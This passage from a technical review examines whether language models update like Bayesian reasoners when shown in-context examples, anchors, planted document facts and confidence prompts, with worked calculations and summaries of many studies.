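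The main experiments used three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Prompts contained between 0 and 128 examples. For each number of examples, Bigelow and colleagues averaged the probability of a trait-consistent answer over 100 random selections of examples. They fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α separately for each model and trait, using 725 averages (25 example counts at each of 29 steering strengths).

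The results followed the predicted S-shaped curve. Steering towards the trait shifted the curve so that fewer examples had the same effect, and steering away from it did the reverse. On held-out data, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The correlation between predicted and actual crossover points was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

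Bigelow and colleagues withheld two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the results at those strengths from the others, so the fitting data always included every number of examples. The high correlations support the claim that the effects of steering and examples add together. They are weaker evidence that someone could measure a model's answers after 16 examples and predict them after 128.

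High-prior traits matter for the plausibility question because the same formula should cover them with a larger b. Bigelow and colleagues tested several, including interest in science, interest in music and a desire to create allies. The held-out correlation was lower, at 0.87, perhaps partly because answers that start near the top have less room to vary. For some of these traits, the probability rose more sharply or levelled off sooner. The formula also fitted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (0.98), which often adopted even the low-prior traits after a few examples. A trait that seems to need too many examples to be within reach for one model may therefore need only a few for another.

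Bigelow and colleagues note that the formula fits averages better than individual results. An average that climbs smoothly from 2% to 98% could come from prompts that each switch abruptly, some after 5 examples and others after 30. A person running one prompt might see either no change or a complete change at a point where the formula gives 50%.

### From traits to numbers

To work out how far a numerical report such as 85% should move, we need a different model from the formula for the odds of "Yes". The simplest Bayesian model for numbers uses normal (Gaussian) distributions. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) uses it to analyse how LLMs estimate lengths and distances. The estimate is an average of the prior value and the new evidence, each weighted in proportion to its precision (1 divided by the square of its standard deviation),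 so the less certain value counts for less.

Suppose the default report is 85 with a spread of 10, meaning that the model could easily have settled on 75 or 95. Suppose it also treats the examples as a single reading of the right figure, again with a spread of 10. The two precisions are equal, so the new report lies halfway between the default and the examples:

- Examples at 75 give 80, a shift of −5.
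- Examples at 55 give 70, a shift of −15.
- Examples at 25 give 55, a shift of −30.

Here the copying has no limit, and the share is 0.50 every time. The weights depend only on the two spreads, so a model can be Bayesian and still give an absurd example as much weight as a believable one.

### Allowing for irrelevant examples

The simple model leaves out the possibility that the examples are irrelevant to the question. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that they are relevant and a 0.2 chance that they are arbitrary numbers, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The calculation for examples at 75 then has four steps.

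1. If the examples are relevant, they can differ from 85 because the default is uncertain and because the examples are. The squared spreads add up to 100 + 100 = 200, which gives a combined spread of about 14.1. A normal distribution with that spread, centred on 85, has a probability density of 0.0220 at 75.
2. If the examples are arbitrary, the density is 1/100, or 0.01, everywhere.
3. Multiplying by the prior chances gives 0.8 × 0.0220 = 0.0176 for relevant and 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 for arbitrary. The chance that the examples are relevant is now 0.0176 ÷ 0.0196, or about 0.90.
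4. Relevant examples would shift the report by −5 and arbitrary ones by nothing, so the average shift is 0.90 × −5, or about −4.5.

The same steps for all three values give:

| Examples at | Density if relevant | Chance of relevance after seeing them | Shift if relevant | Resulting shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.0220 | 0.90 | −5 | −4.5 |
| 55 | 0.0030 | 0.54 | −15 | −8.1 |
| 25 | 0.0000035 | 0.001 | −30 | −0.04 |

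Examples near 60 pull the report the most, by about 8.8 points. The pull fades for lower examples, and examples at 25 are so unlikely to be relevant that the report stays at almost exactly 85. The literal hypothesis predicts this falling-back pattern.

The figures are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to a real model. They also ignore that real reports cluster on a few high values and cannot exceed 100. The normal distribution for the default puts about 7% of its probability above 100.

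The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumptions. If the default has a spread of 20 instead of 10, examples at 25 lower the report by about 7.8 points instead of 0.04. A wider range of examples can move a model that is less sure of its own answer, which is close to what Egidi and Hasson proposed for people. The source of the examples also matters. If the prompt describes the numbers as random, lowering the prior chance of relevance from 0.8 to 0.1, examples at 75 shift the report by about 1 point instead of 4.5.

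The shift levels off if the examples are certainly relevant and their errors follow a double-exponential distribution, which makes large errors more common than a normal distribution does. Each extra point of error then reduces the probability by the same factor. If the average error is 10 points, examples at 75, 55 and 25 shift the report by about −5.0, −9.7 and −10.0, and more extreme examples also shift it by −10. Distributions between the double-exponential and the normal can produce the remaining pattern, a shrinking share. All four patterns are therefore compatible with Bayes' rule, so observing one of them is better evidence about the model's assumptions than about whether it is Bayesian.

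Enough repetition can make even implausible examples change the report. So far the whole set of examples has counted as one reading. If each example counts as a separate reading, five examples at 25 still barely change the report. With 12, the examples are about as likely to be relevant as not, and the report drops to about 56. With 20, it drops to about 28. Twenty arbitrary numbers between 0 and 100 would almost never all be 25, so their agreement is strong evidence that the examples are relevant. As with the traits, implausibility then only raises the number of examples needed.

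This depends on how the model expects irrelevant examples to look. Someone filling in a template might type the same arbitrary number 20 times. If the model allows for that, the examples' agreement is no evidence that they are relevant, and the report stays near 85 however many there are. An experiment could test this by varying both the value in the examples and the number of examples. If the number of examples were fixed, the experiment could show the report falling back to near 85 without showing that more examples would prevent this.

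### Whether a good fit shows inference

A formula based on Bayes' rule can fit a model's answers even if the model infers nothing. Suppose a model finds the earlier statements most similar to the new one and copies their answers, with each further example having slightly less effect than the one before. The probability of a trait-consistent answer could then rise along the same S-shaped curve, and b and γ would describe its shape without representing a belief or evidence. The mixture of "Yes" and "No" answers in Bigelow and colleagues' examples rules out copying the most common answer, but not copying from similar statements.

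Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian formula with three formulas that have no Bayesian interpretation. On seven real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and between 0.160 and 0.168 for the others. On small models trained on artificial data, the Bayesian formula did better at the harder task of predicting the rest of each curve from the first 5%, with an error of 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the next best. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but do not prove it.

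Ma and colleagues faced the same problem with numbers, since a model whose estimates always drift towards a fixed value can look just like one that averages its evidence with a prior. They therefore changed the conditions, for example by blurring an image, and checked whether the model relied more on its prior, as a Bayesian would. More accurate models generally adapted in the right direction, but accuracy didn't guarantee a sound method. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect on text but combined text and images inefficiently.

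Stricter tests check for behavior that no Bayesian would show. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran one in which a model that has seen 50 coin flips makes a prediction, generates more flips itself, and predicts again. Across many repetitions the average prediction should not change, because the generated flips contain no new information. Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models mostly passed when they generated 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failed more often when they generated 100. Most also failed a version with normally distributed numbers. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

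Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found by contrast that models broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, and that most of the errors came from poor priors. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a model can respond sensibly to real flips and still drift when it generates its own.

In newer studies, models update in the right direction more reliably than by the right amount. In *BayesBench* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues gave seven open models 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often overshot towards 0 or 100%. The order of the evidence can also matter. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models decided whether to convict a defendant as evidence arrived. Conviction rates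 fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, even when the prompt told the models to use Bayes' rule, under which the order should make no difference.

The strength of the evidence, which γ is meant to capture, also varies between models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured how far 16 pieces of evidence moved models towards the correct verdict on scientific claims. The average shift was equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 2.7 for Qwen3 without reasoning, but only by about 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. A large shift can reflect good use of evidence or overreaction, so its size alone does not show which model was more rational.

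The most direct challenge comes from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They gave models 64 coin flips, either written out one by one or summarised as counts of heads and tails. They then added 16 new flips and used the change in each model's estimate to calculate how many flips the earlier evidence was worth to the model. A Bayesian would count it as 64 flips in both formats. Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the calculated value ranged from 20 to 53 for the written-out flips and from 9 to 151 for the summary. Two models, or one model with two prompts, can therefore give the same estimate but respond very differently to new evidence.

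Li and colleagues propose that models re-estimate each answer from the text in their context instead of keeping a running count of evidence. When three of the open models reasoned before answering, they wrote the counts into the text and then weighted the 64 flips as 58 to 67 flips, whether the flips were written out or summarized. Among the newest commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 weighted both formats as close to 64 flips, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the written-out flips. A set of worked 55% examples might likewise shift a self-report by a different amount than a sentence stating that earlier answers averaged 55%, though Li and colleagues tested only coin flips.

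Li and colleagues' results also limit what the steering experiments can establish. Bigelow and colleagues' formula treats steering as a change to the prior, and it fits when the steering stays on throughout. Li and colleagues also tried changing the activations once, at the end of the flips. In two 8-billion-parameter models, this produced the intended prediction. The effect largely disappeared after 16 new flips but persisted after an unrelated passage of the same length. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model kept much of the change. In the smaller models, the edit changed the answer without supplying the evidence that would normally support it.

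*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical paper, accepts that trained models can approximate Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, but points out that Xie and colleagues' proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. Self-reports add another difficulty. In Xie and colleagues' account, the model infers what kind of text it is continuing. After 64 examples of a narcissist's answers, it may correctly infer that the next answer should also be a narcissist's, without learning anything about its own behaviour. Its report would then be ungrounded even though the update was real inference. To find out whether a report depends on the model's own state, researchers need experiments that change that state directly.

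## Experiments on models' estimates of outside facts

Questions about outside facts, such as the length of a river or the maximum dose of a drug, are easier to study than self-reports because a researcher can look up the right answer.

An anchor's plausibility to a model depends on the model's certainty about its own answer and the anchor's distance from that answer. Suppose two models both estimate that a river is 1,000 km long. For one, only lengths within about 50 km of that are plausible, while for the other, anything from 600 to 1,400 km is. An anchor of 1,300 km is 300 km from both estimates but plausible only to the less certain model. Most experiments vary only one of these factors, and their results are easy to misread as being about both.

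### How far numbers move models

Huang and colleagues compiled 100 questions about quantities that language models were unlikely to know, such as the number of fjords in Norway. For 60 of these questions, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than an anchor and then gave an estimate. The average anchoring index ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to 0.62 for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Typical values for people are 0.4 to 0.6.

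The other 40 questions each followed an irrelevant statement, such as one about a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight. These statements changed the answers by 8% on average in the reasoning model Qwen3-235B and by 62% in Llama 3.2 1B. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations in which they told the AI sellers to use anchoring. They too found reasoning models less prone to the anchoring effect.

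Huang and colleagues' averages probably overstate the effect of anchors because they ignore the direction of each change. A high anchor that lowers an estimate still counts as anchoring, and random variation between answers adds to the percentage changes. Under a stricter standard, which required a statistically significant difference of a minimum size, the models showed anchoring on 22% to 61% of the questions.

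### Sure models resist, even when they are wrong

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested whether a model's certainty predicts its resistance to anchoring. They randomly chose 50 questions from a collection of human anchoring experiments and put a statement about a slot machine before each. They used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three from the Llama family and three from the Qwen family. The three in each family were a base model, trained only to continue text; a model trained further to follow instructions; and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

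Owusu and Feldman fixed nine possible answers to each question, rather than letting the models answer freely. They calculated the probability the model gave each answer with and without the anchor. They defined certainty as the highest of the nine probabilities without the anchor. To measure the anchor's effect, they added up the sizes of the nine changes in probability and halved the total. For example, if an anchor moves 5 percentage points of probability from the answer 76 to the answer 79 and changes nothing else, the effect is 0.05.

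Anchors had less effect on questions where the model was surer. When certainty was one standard deviation higher, the effect was about 0.04 smaller. Accuracy made no significant difference after Owusu and Feldman controlled for certainty, so anchors had about as much effect when a model was sure of a wrong answer as when it was sure of the right one. The main results held when they repeated the analysis with 99 questions. When Owusu and Feldman pooled the models in each group, the link with certainty was stronger in the instruction-trained and distilled models than in the base models.

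Part of the certainty result may be simple arithmetic. Suppose an anchor triples the odds of the value it names. If the model divides its probability evenly among nine answers, that value rises from 11% to 27%. If the model instead gives another answer 92% and the remaining eight 1% each, the value rises from 1% to about 3%. The same tripling adds 16 percentage points when the model is unsure but only 2 when it is sure. Bayes' rule gives the same pattern when equal evidence updates a weak prior and a strong one, so a separate mechanism for rejecting anchors isn't needed to explain the difference.

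Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman found in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) that high anchors had more effect than low ones, although both use largely the same pathways inside the models. The difference was clearest in the instruction-trained models, where high anchors pulled estimates upwards on 78% of questions for Llama and 86% for Qwen, while low anchors pulled them downwards on only 64% and 50%. Low anchors therefore moved Qwen's estimates downwards no more often than chance, and the changes in probability may have been instability rather than anchoring.

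Owusu and Feldman did not test absurd anchors, such as 140 for Gandhi's age at death. Their anchors for that question were 64 and 79, the same pair Strack and Mussweiler had used as plausible anchors. The nine possible answers also ran from 64 to 79, so the models could not have given an absurd answer. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) let six small, older models answer with any whole percentage from 0 to 100, but every pair of anchors was 55 points apart. The high anchors mostly raised the estimates, but the design could not show whether a wider gap would have changed the effect.

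### Known facts and invented quantities

In a more extreme test of certainty, Bose (2026, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*) asked gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, about general-knowledge facts it knew and about invented commodities. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 for the general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented quantities, where the model more or less repeated the anchor. Bose gives about 0.49 as the comparable figure for people.

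The results hardly depended on the rest of the prompt. Bose used six versions, telling the model in some that this was a study of anchoring and giving it an agreeable or disagreeable personality in some. The index for known facts was 0 in all six. Telling the model about the study slightly raised the index for invented quantities.

Strack and Mussweiler expected people who know an answer to give it regardless of the anchor, and this model behaved that way on typical questions. Some answers could still have moved without changing the median of 0.

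Bose points out that the near-total copying of anchors on invented quantities may be rational, even though it looks like a serious bias. When the commodity does not exist, the number in the prompt is the only information available for the estimate. In the simple Bayesian average, an index of 0.95 requires the model's own guess to have only about 4.4 times the spread of the anchor. A guess at an unknown quantity could easily be that uncertain, since even the number of digits in the answer may be unclear.

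Bose tested anchoring on only one model and did not include facts that the model partly knew, so we can't tell whether it would have moved partway towards the anchor on such questions, as people often do. Huang and colleagues found averages of 0.28 to 0.62 for real but unfamiliar quantities, which suggests that some models do move partway. But an average of 0.5 could also come from a model that ignores the anchor on half the questions and copies it on the rest.

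On 3% to 4% of the items about invented quantities, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger. This hints that anchors have less effect when they fall outside a plausible range, even when the model has no information about the item itself.

Repeating a number from the prompt can also be correct. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models' probability estimates in a range of scenarios. When the scenario stated the base rate, every model reported it without bias. When the models had to infer the probability, 14 were too optimistic and two, both from Anthropic, were too pessimistic.

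A model has less reason to copy a number if the prompt says it is random. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* tested this with 50 real quantities, using anchors of 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. A 300 m tower, for example, would have anchors of 450 m and 200 m. The index used logarithms so that both anchors were equally far from the true value. When the prompt said the anchors came from an unrelated random-number generator, the average index was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3-8B therefore followed an uninformative number almost completely, while gpt-oss-120b's result agrees with Bose's finding for known facts.

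Two newer commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, also had small indices. For GPT-6.1 Sol, this may be more because it knew the answers than because it could recognise useless numbers, since a check on practice questions had found that it already knew too many of the answers. The answer format also mattered. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20. The study's anchors were fairly mild, at most 1.5 times too high or too low.

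### Planted facts from believable to absurd

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, did vary the distance, although the six models they tested are now old. They gave models documents that answered 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and then altered the answers in the documents. They multiplied most numerical answers by factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved dates by up to 100 years. The altered names ranged from slightly wrong to comical. For example, Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

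Models adopted the planted answer less often the further it was from the original. For example, a model that put the maximum daily dose of olanzapine at 20 mg accepted a document that gave 45 mg, but still answered 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. In cases where the model knew the right answer but the document was wrong, Claude Opus adopted the document's answer 31% of the time, GPT-4o 61% and GPT-3.5 63%.

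Adoption rates alone do not establish the falling-back pattern, although these results look like it. Models usually gave either their own answer or the document's, so the rate measures how often they adopted the document's answer, not how far their average answer moved. Suppose a model's own answer is the true dose, 20 mg. It adopts the document's answer 60% of the time when the document gives 30 mg, and 20% of the time when it gives 200 mg. The model's average answer rises by 0.6 × 10 = 6 mg in the first case and by 0.2 × 180 = 36 mg in the second. The share falls from 0.60 to 0.20 but the movement grows, which is the shrinking-share pattern. Yet whenever the model rejects a document, its answer returns all the way to 20 mg.

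If a model rarely accepts an absurd number but adopts it completely when it does, the effect may matter more in practice than the average answer suggests. A doctor who asks for the dose once will get either 20 mg or 200 mg, not the average of 56 mg.

Distance from the reference answer is also not always a good measure of implausibility. Another of Wu and colleagues' examples gives the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of over 700 km/h. The model accepted a time ten times longer, just over eight minutes, which is much more believable than the reference answer. But it also accepted 19.6 seconds, so its acceptance of times wasn't based on what a skater could do.

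Wu and colleagues measured certainty separately, using the probability of the tokens in the model's answer without a document. The higher this probability was, the less often the model adopted the document's answer. In the strongest case, a 10-percentage-point increase in probability was associated with a 4.5-point drop in adoption. GPT-4o's token probabilities also contained useful information that its answers did not reflect. Wu and colleagues ranked its answers without the document by probability, and separately ranked its answers with the document. Choosing whichever answer ranked higher in its own group raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%.

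Telling GPT-4 to use reasonable judgement, rather than follow the document strictly, lowered the adoption rate and made it fall more steeply as the model's certainty rose. A low adoption rate may therefore partly reflect how the model interprets the user's instructions about the document.

### Claims from documents and users

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested whether the source of a claim changes its influence on a model's answers. They gave 27 models multiple-choice questions about common sense and mathematics, along with right or wrong claims from a document, a user or both. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. Further training after the initial stage strengthened this preference for documents. Llama models, on average, favored users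 before the further training and documents after it.

Most of the models did not distinguish well between helpful and harmful claims. They adopted a correct claim in place of their own wrong answer 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the source and the question set. But they kept their own correct answer when given a wrong claim only 31% to 41% of the time. Training on varied combinations of claims made them better at telling helpful claims from harmful ones.

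Models were more easily swayed by more elaborate claims. Li, Chu and colleagues compared bare statements of an answer with claims that GPT-4o had written to fit the question. On the common-sense questions, prior knowledge of the answer multiplied a model's odds of being right by about 26 when the claims were bare, but by only about 14 when they were written to fit the question. The way a claim is presented can therefore change how much a model relies on its own knowledge, even when the answer it supports is the same. The study did not compare plausible claims with absurd ones.

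Position can also matter. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave AI agents the same search results and changed only whether a document supporting the wrong answer came before or after one supporting the right answer. This produced an effect of 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine models. The study calls this anchoring, but it varied the order of the sources rather than the distance between a number and the model's answer.

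### Counting errors to match the prompt

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages, each with three to seven errors. One prompt asked only whether the text had errors. Others gave an exact but false count, either two above the true number or two below it. These false counts differed by four, and the GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors with the high count than with the low one. The two Gemini models reported only 0.1 to 0.2 more.

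Yang also reports how many errors each model found when given no count, so we can calculate how far the false counts shifted each model from its own answer. The first three columns show how far the average reported count was above or below the true number. The figures in brackets show that shift as a share of the distance from the model's own answer to the stated count.

| Model | No stated count | Told two too many | Told two too few |
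|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | +2.0 (1.00) | −1.7 (0.92) |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | +2.0 (1.00) | −1.3 (0.92) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | +2.0 (0.99) | −1.6 (0.83) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +1.9 (1.17) | −1.7 (0.93) |

GPT-5.4 is the most striking case. On its own, it reported about seven errors too many, so even the inflated count was more than five below its usual answer, yet it repeated that count every time. The low count was about nine below its usual answer, and the model still moved 92% of the way to it. At least over this range, GPT-5.4 copied the count almost regardless of how far it was from its usual answer.

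However, the prompts asserted how many errors there were and told the model to find them, so a model might have matched the count because it was following instructions. Yang does not claim to separate anchoring from imitation or instruction following. The Gemini models' small response is also ambiguous, because they reported too few errors under every prompt and may tend to report few errors whatever number they are given.

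The models matched the stated count without getting much better at finding the errors. When Yang stated the true count for 83 of the passages, a score based only on the number of errors rose by 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a score based on the actual corrections rose by only 0.04. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error when it was given no count. When told there were six, it repeated that correction and added five unfounded ones, including four for spaces that did not exist. A model can therefore take an accurate-looking count from the prompt, even when it supplies a list that seems to support it.

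### Why certainty and distance need separate tests

An anchor's distance can have opposite effects depending on how sure the model is. The two models that put a river at 1,000 km illustrate this. Suppose the sure model's answer has a spread of 25 km and the unsure model's has a spread of 200 km. Both treat a relevant anchor as a reading with a spread of 50 km. Both also allow a 0.2 chance that the anchor is an arbitrary number between 0 and 2,000. The Bayesian calculation used earlier for irrelevant examples then gives these shifts, with the share of the distance in brackets:

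| Model | Anchor at 1,100 km | Anchor at 1,500 km |
|---|---|---|
| Sure (spread 25 km) | 18 km (0.18) | 0 km (0.00) |
| Unsure (spread 200 km) | 88 km (0.88) | 212 km (0.42) |

These figures are invented, but they show how studies can seem to disagree. A researcher who tested only the sure model would conclude that distant anchors stop affecting estimates, while one who tested only the unsure model would find that they move estimates further.

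Wu and colleagues measured certainty and distance but charted adoption against each one separately. They also measured distance from the reference answer, which can differ from the model's own, as with the 20 mg and 30 mg doses of olanzapine. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would ask the model each question many times without an anchor and group the questions by how much its answers vary. They would then place anchors at several distances from the model's median answer, including some far outside the range of its answers, and measure both how far the answers move on average and how often the model adopts the anchor outright.

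The same design could test self-reports if the researcher measures the model's certainty about the report itself. A model can be certain that the Elbe flows into the North Sea but uncertain whether to report 85% or 95% confidence. The number in an example might then easily change its stated confidence, even though no anchor would change its answer about the river.

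## Experiments on the confidence a model states

To find out how far examples move a model's stated confidence, we first need to know what it states without them.

### Default values

Models tend to choose from a few high values when they state their confidence. Qwen3-32B, for instance, used only eight distinct values on one dataset. Stated confidence can also depend little on how hard the questions are. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested Llama 3.2 90B on physics questions at two levels. It got 65% of the high-school questions right and stated 92% confidence on average. On expert-level questions, it got 40% right and stated 83%. GPT-4o was more confident on a harder set of questions than on an easier one. It stated 87% confidence on SimpleQA, where it got 31% right, and 77% on Natural Questions, where it got 74% right.

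Stated confidence also changes little when a model changes its answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) had 11 models answer each question ten times. If two answers contradict each other, at most one can be right, so a useful confidence figure should often differ between them. But on one set of questions, stated confidence differed by only about 3 points more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. On another set, it differed by 7 points more.

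Some newer models do better. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. The models' stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96, respectively, although they made only eight and nine mistakes.

When a model's stated confidence clusters around a few values, it is harder to say which examples are plausible. If a model nearly always states 90%, 95% or 100%, an example at 75% is outside its usual range, even though the model might accept it. Training can also change the values a model usually states, so researchers need to measure them separately for each model.

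### Three worked examples

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested whether examples improve stated confidence. They asked three models to estimate, before answering a question, how likely they were to answer it correctly. The prompt listed ten ranges, from 0.0–0.1 ("Almost no chance") to 0.9–1.0 ("Almost certain"), so the models saw the whole scale even without examples. A second version of the prompt added three worked examples from the same dataset.

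Yang and colleagues had each model answer every question 100 times and compared its stated confidence with the share of attempts it got right. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the two, so lower scores are better. If a model states a confidence of 0.9 and gets a question right in 60 of 100 attempts, that question contributes 0.3², or 0.09, to the average.

| Model | Trivia, no examples | Trivia, three examples | Arithmetic, no examples | Arithmetic, three examples |
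|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.2717 | 0.2802 | 0.0444 | 0.0423 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2459 | 0.2724 | 0.0455 | 0.0429 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.1204 | 0.1217 | 0.0247 | 0.0237 |

The examples slightly improved all three models' scores on arithmetic and worsened them on trivia. With the examples, Olmo's confidence on trivia scored worse than random numbers between 0 and 1, which would have scored 0.2745. But most of the changes were small. Halving the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed the score more than the examples did in five of the six comparisons.

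The Brier score measures the quality of the reports, not how far they moved towards the values in the examples. Copying those values can improve the score, just as it can improve calibration. Suppose a model gets nine out of ten questions right and randomly states 80% on half of them and 100% on the rest. Its expected Brier score is 0.10. If it copies 90% from the examples every time, the score improves to 0.09.

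The arithmetic results suggest that the examples affected some reports more than others. Without examples, the models' calibration error on arithmetic was at most 0.018, so raising or lowering every report by the same amount could have improved the Brier score by no more than 0.018², or about 0.0003. The improvements were larger, between 0.0010 and 0.0026. They could have come from pulling scattered reports towards a common value or from better judgement about individual questions.

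### A template with 85 in it

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that takes images as well as text, on 100 photographs of food. The model had to choose the right dish from four options and state its confidence. The prompt showed the format with an example reply that gave the answer "pizza" and a confidence of 85.

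Ferdous repeated the test with blurred, compressed, darkened and otherwise degraded versions of the photographs, for 19 conditions in total. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all of them. Its accuracy was 99% on the original photographs. On the darkest ones, it stated 87% confidence on average but was right only 22% of the time, which is slightly worse than guessing.

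Ferdous acknowledges that the template may partly explain the nearly constant figure. The model usually stated 90%, so it was not just copying the 85, but the example may have pulled its reports towards that value or suggested that a high number was expected. We can't calculate how far the reports moved, because Ferdous had no usable results without the example. In a trial with five photographs, one prompt without the example produced only numbers, such as 100, and another produced only answers. The model may only have been repeating the top of the scale when it gave 100, since the prompt asked for a rating "from 0 to 100". If 100 was instead its default confidence, a report of 90 had moved two thirds of the way to 85.

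The darkest photographs are also weak evidence of copying. The probabilities the model assigned to its own answers fell by only about 6 points there, while accuracy fell by 77, so even a report based faithfully on those probabilities would have reflected little of the drop in accuracy. The milder conditions are stronger evidence, because the answer probabilities usually ranked right answers well above wrong ones, while stated confidence was often no better than chance at separating them. However, some of these comparisons depend on very few errors, since the model made only one mistake on the original photographs.

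A model may not follow the format even when it is given an example. Ferdous tried three prompts, including one with the same pizza example, on a second model, SmolVLM. It gave a usable confidence figure in only one of 15 attempts.

### Instructions to be cautious or confident

A prompt that contains no number can also change the confidence a model states. In *Calibrating LLM Confidence with Semantic Steering*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B questions from seven datasets, with prompts that told them to be very cautious, cautious, confident or very confident, or that included no such instruction. The "very cautious" and "very confident" prompts moved stated confidence in the intended direction, but the milder ones did not reliably do so. Earlier work by Xiong and colleagues found that prompts had a negligible effect, perhaps partly because the wording was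 too weak. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

When GPT-3.5 counted objects, telling it to be very cautious improved both its calibration and its AUROC. A uniform shift in confidence can't change the AUROC, so the instruction must have lowered confidence more on some questions than on others.

Zhou and colleagues used this unevenness to estimate confidence. They asked each question with all five prompts and combined the replies:

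final confidence = average confidence × share of replies giving the most common answer × 1/(1 + standard deviation ÷ average confidence)

If the five confidence figures average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and four of the five answers agree, the method multiplies the average by 0.8 for the spread in confidence and by 0.8 for the agreement, giving a final confidence of about 0.51. If neither the figures nor the answers had varied, the final confidence would have been 0.8. For GPT-4 answering without step-by-step reasoning, the method reduced the average calibration error from 0.233 to 0.162 and raised the AUROC from 0.58 to 0.69. Some of that gain may come from comparing the answers rather than from changes in the stated confidence.

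Owusu and Feldman found that anchors affect models less when the models are surer of an answer, which fits the idea that movement reveals uncertainty. But an instruction, unlike an example, gives a direction and no target value, so we can't calculate a share of the distance moved. A model told to be very cautious may also lower its figures simply to follow the instruction.

### Asking before the model answers

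Xu and colleagues tested whether answering questions first makes a model more confident. In their "quiz-like" version, a model answered ten questions and estimated how many it had got right. In the answer-free version, it only estimated how many of the same ten questions it could answer. Xu and colleagues then collected its answers with a separate prompt so they could compare the estimate with its performance.

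They used multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high-school to expert level. Averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, answer-free estimation reduced the calibration error from 24.7 to 14.5 percentage points for Llama 3 70B, from 38.7 to 13.8 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 17.9 to 13.2 for GPT-4o. (These averages come from the results for each subject, because the study's summary column swaps the Claude and GPT-4o figures.)

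Most of the improvement came on difficult questions, where the models had been overconfident. On some easy ones, the method made Llama and Claude underconfident. They got about 90% of the college biology questions right, but their calibration errors rose from 5.0 and 7.9 points, respectively, to 17.1 for both.

The biggest change came when GPT-4o estimated its performance on 100 SimpleQA questions. Its average confidence was 78% when it answered first and 25% when it did not, and its accuracy was 36% either way. On Natural Questions, where its accuracy was 74%, its average confidence was 78% when it answered first and 75% when it did not. The SimpleQA result needs checking, because Xu and colleagues also report a calibration error of 6 points for the estimates made without answering first. That error can't be smaller than the 11-point gap between average confidence and accuracy, so at least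 one of the figures must be wrong.

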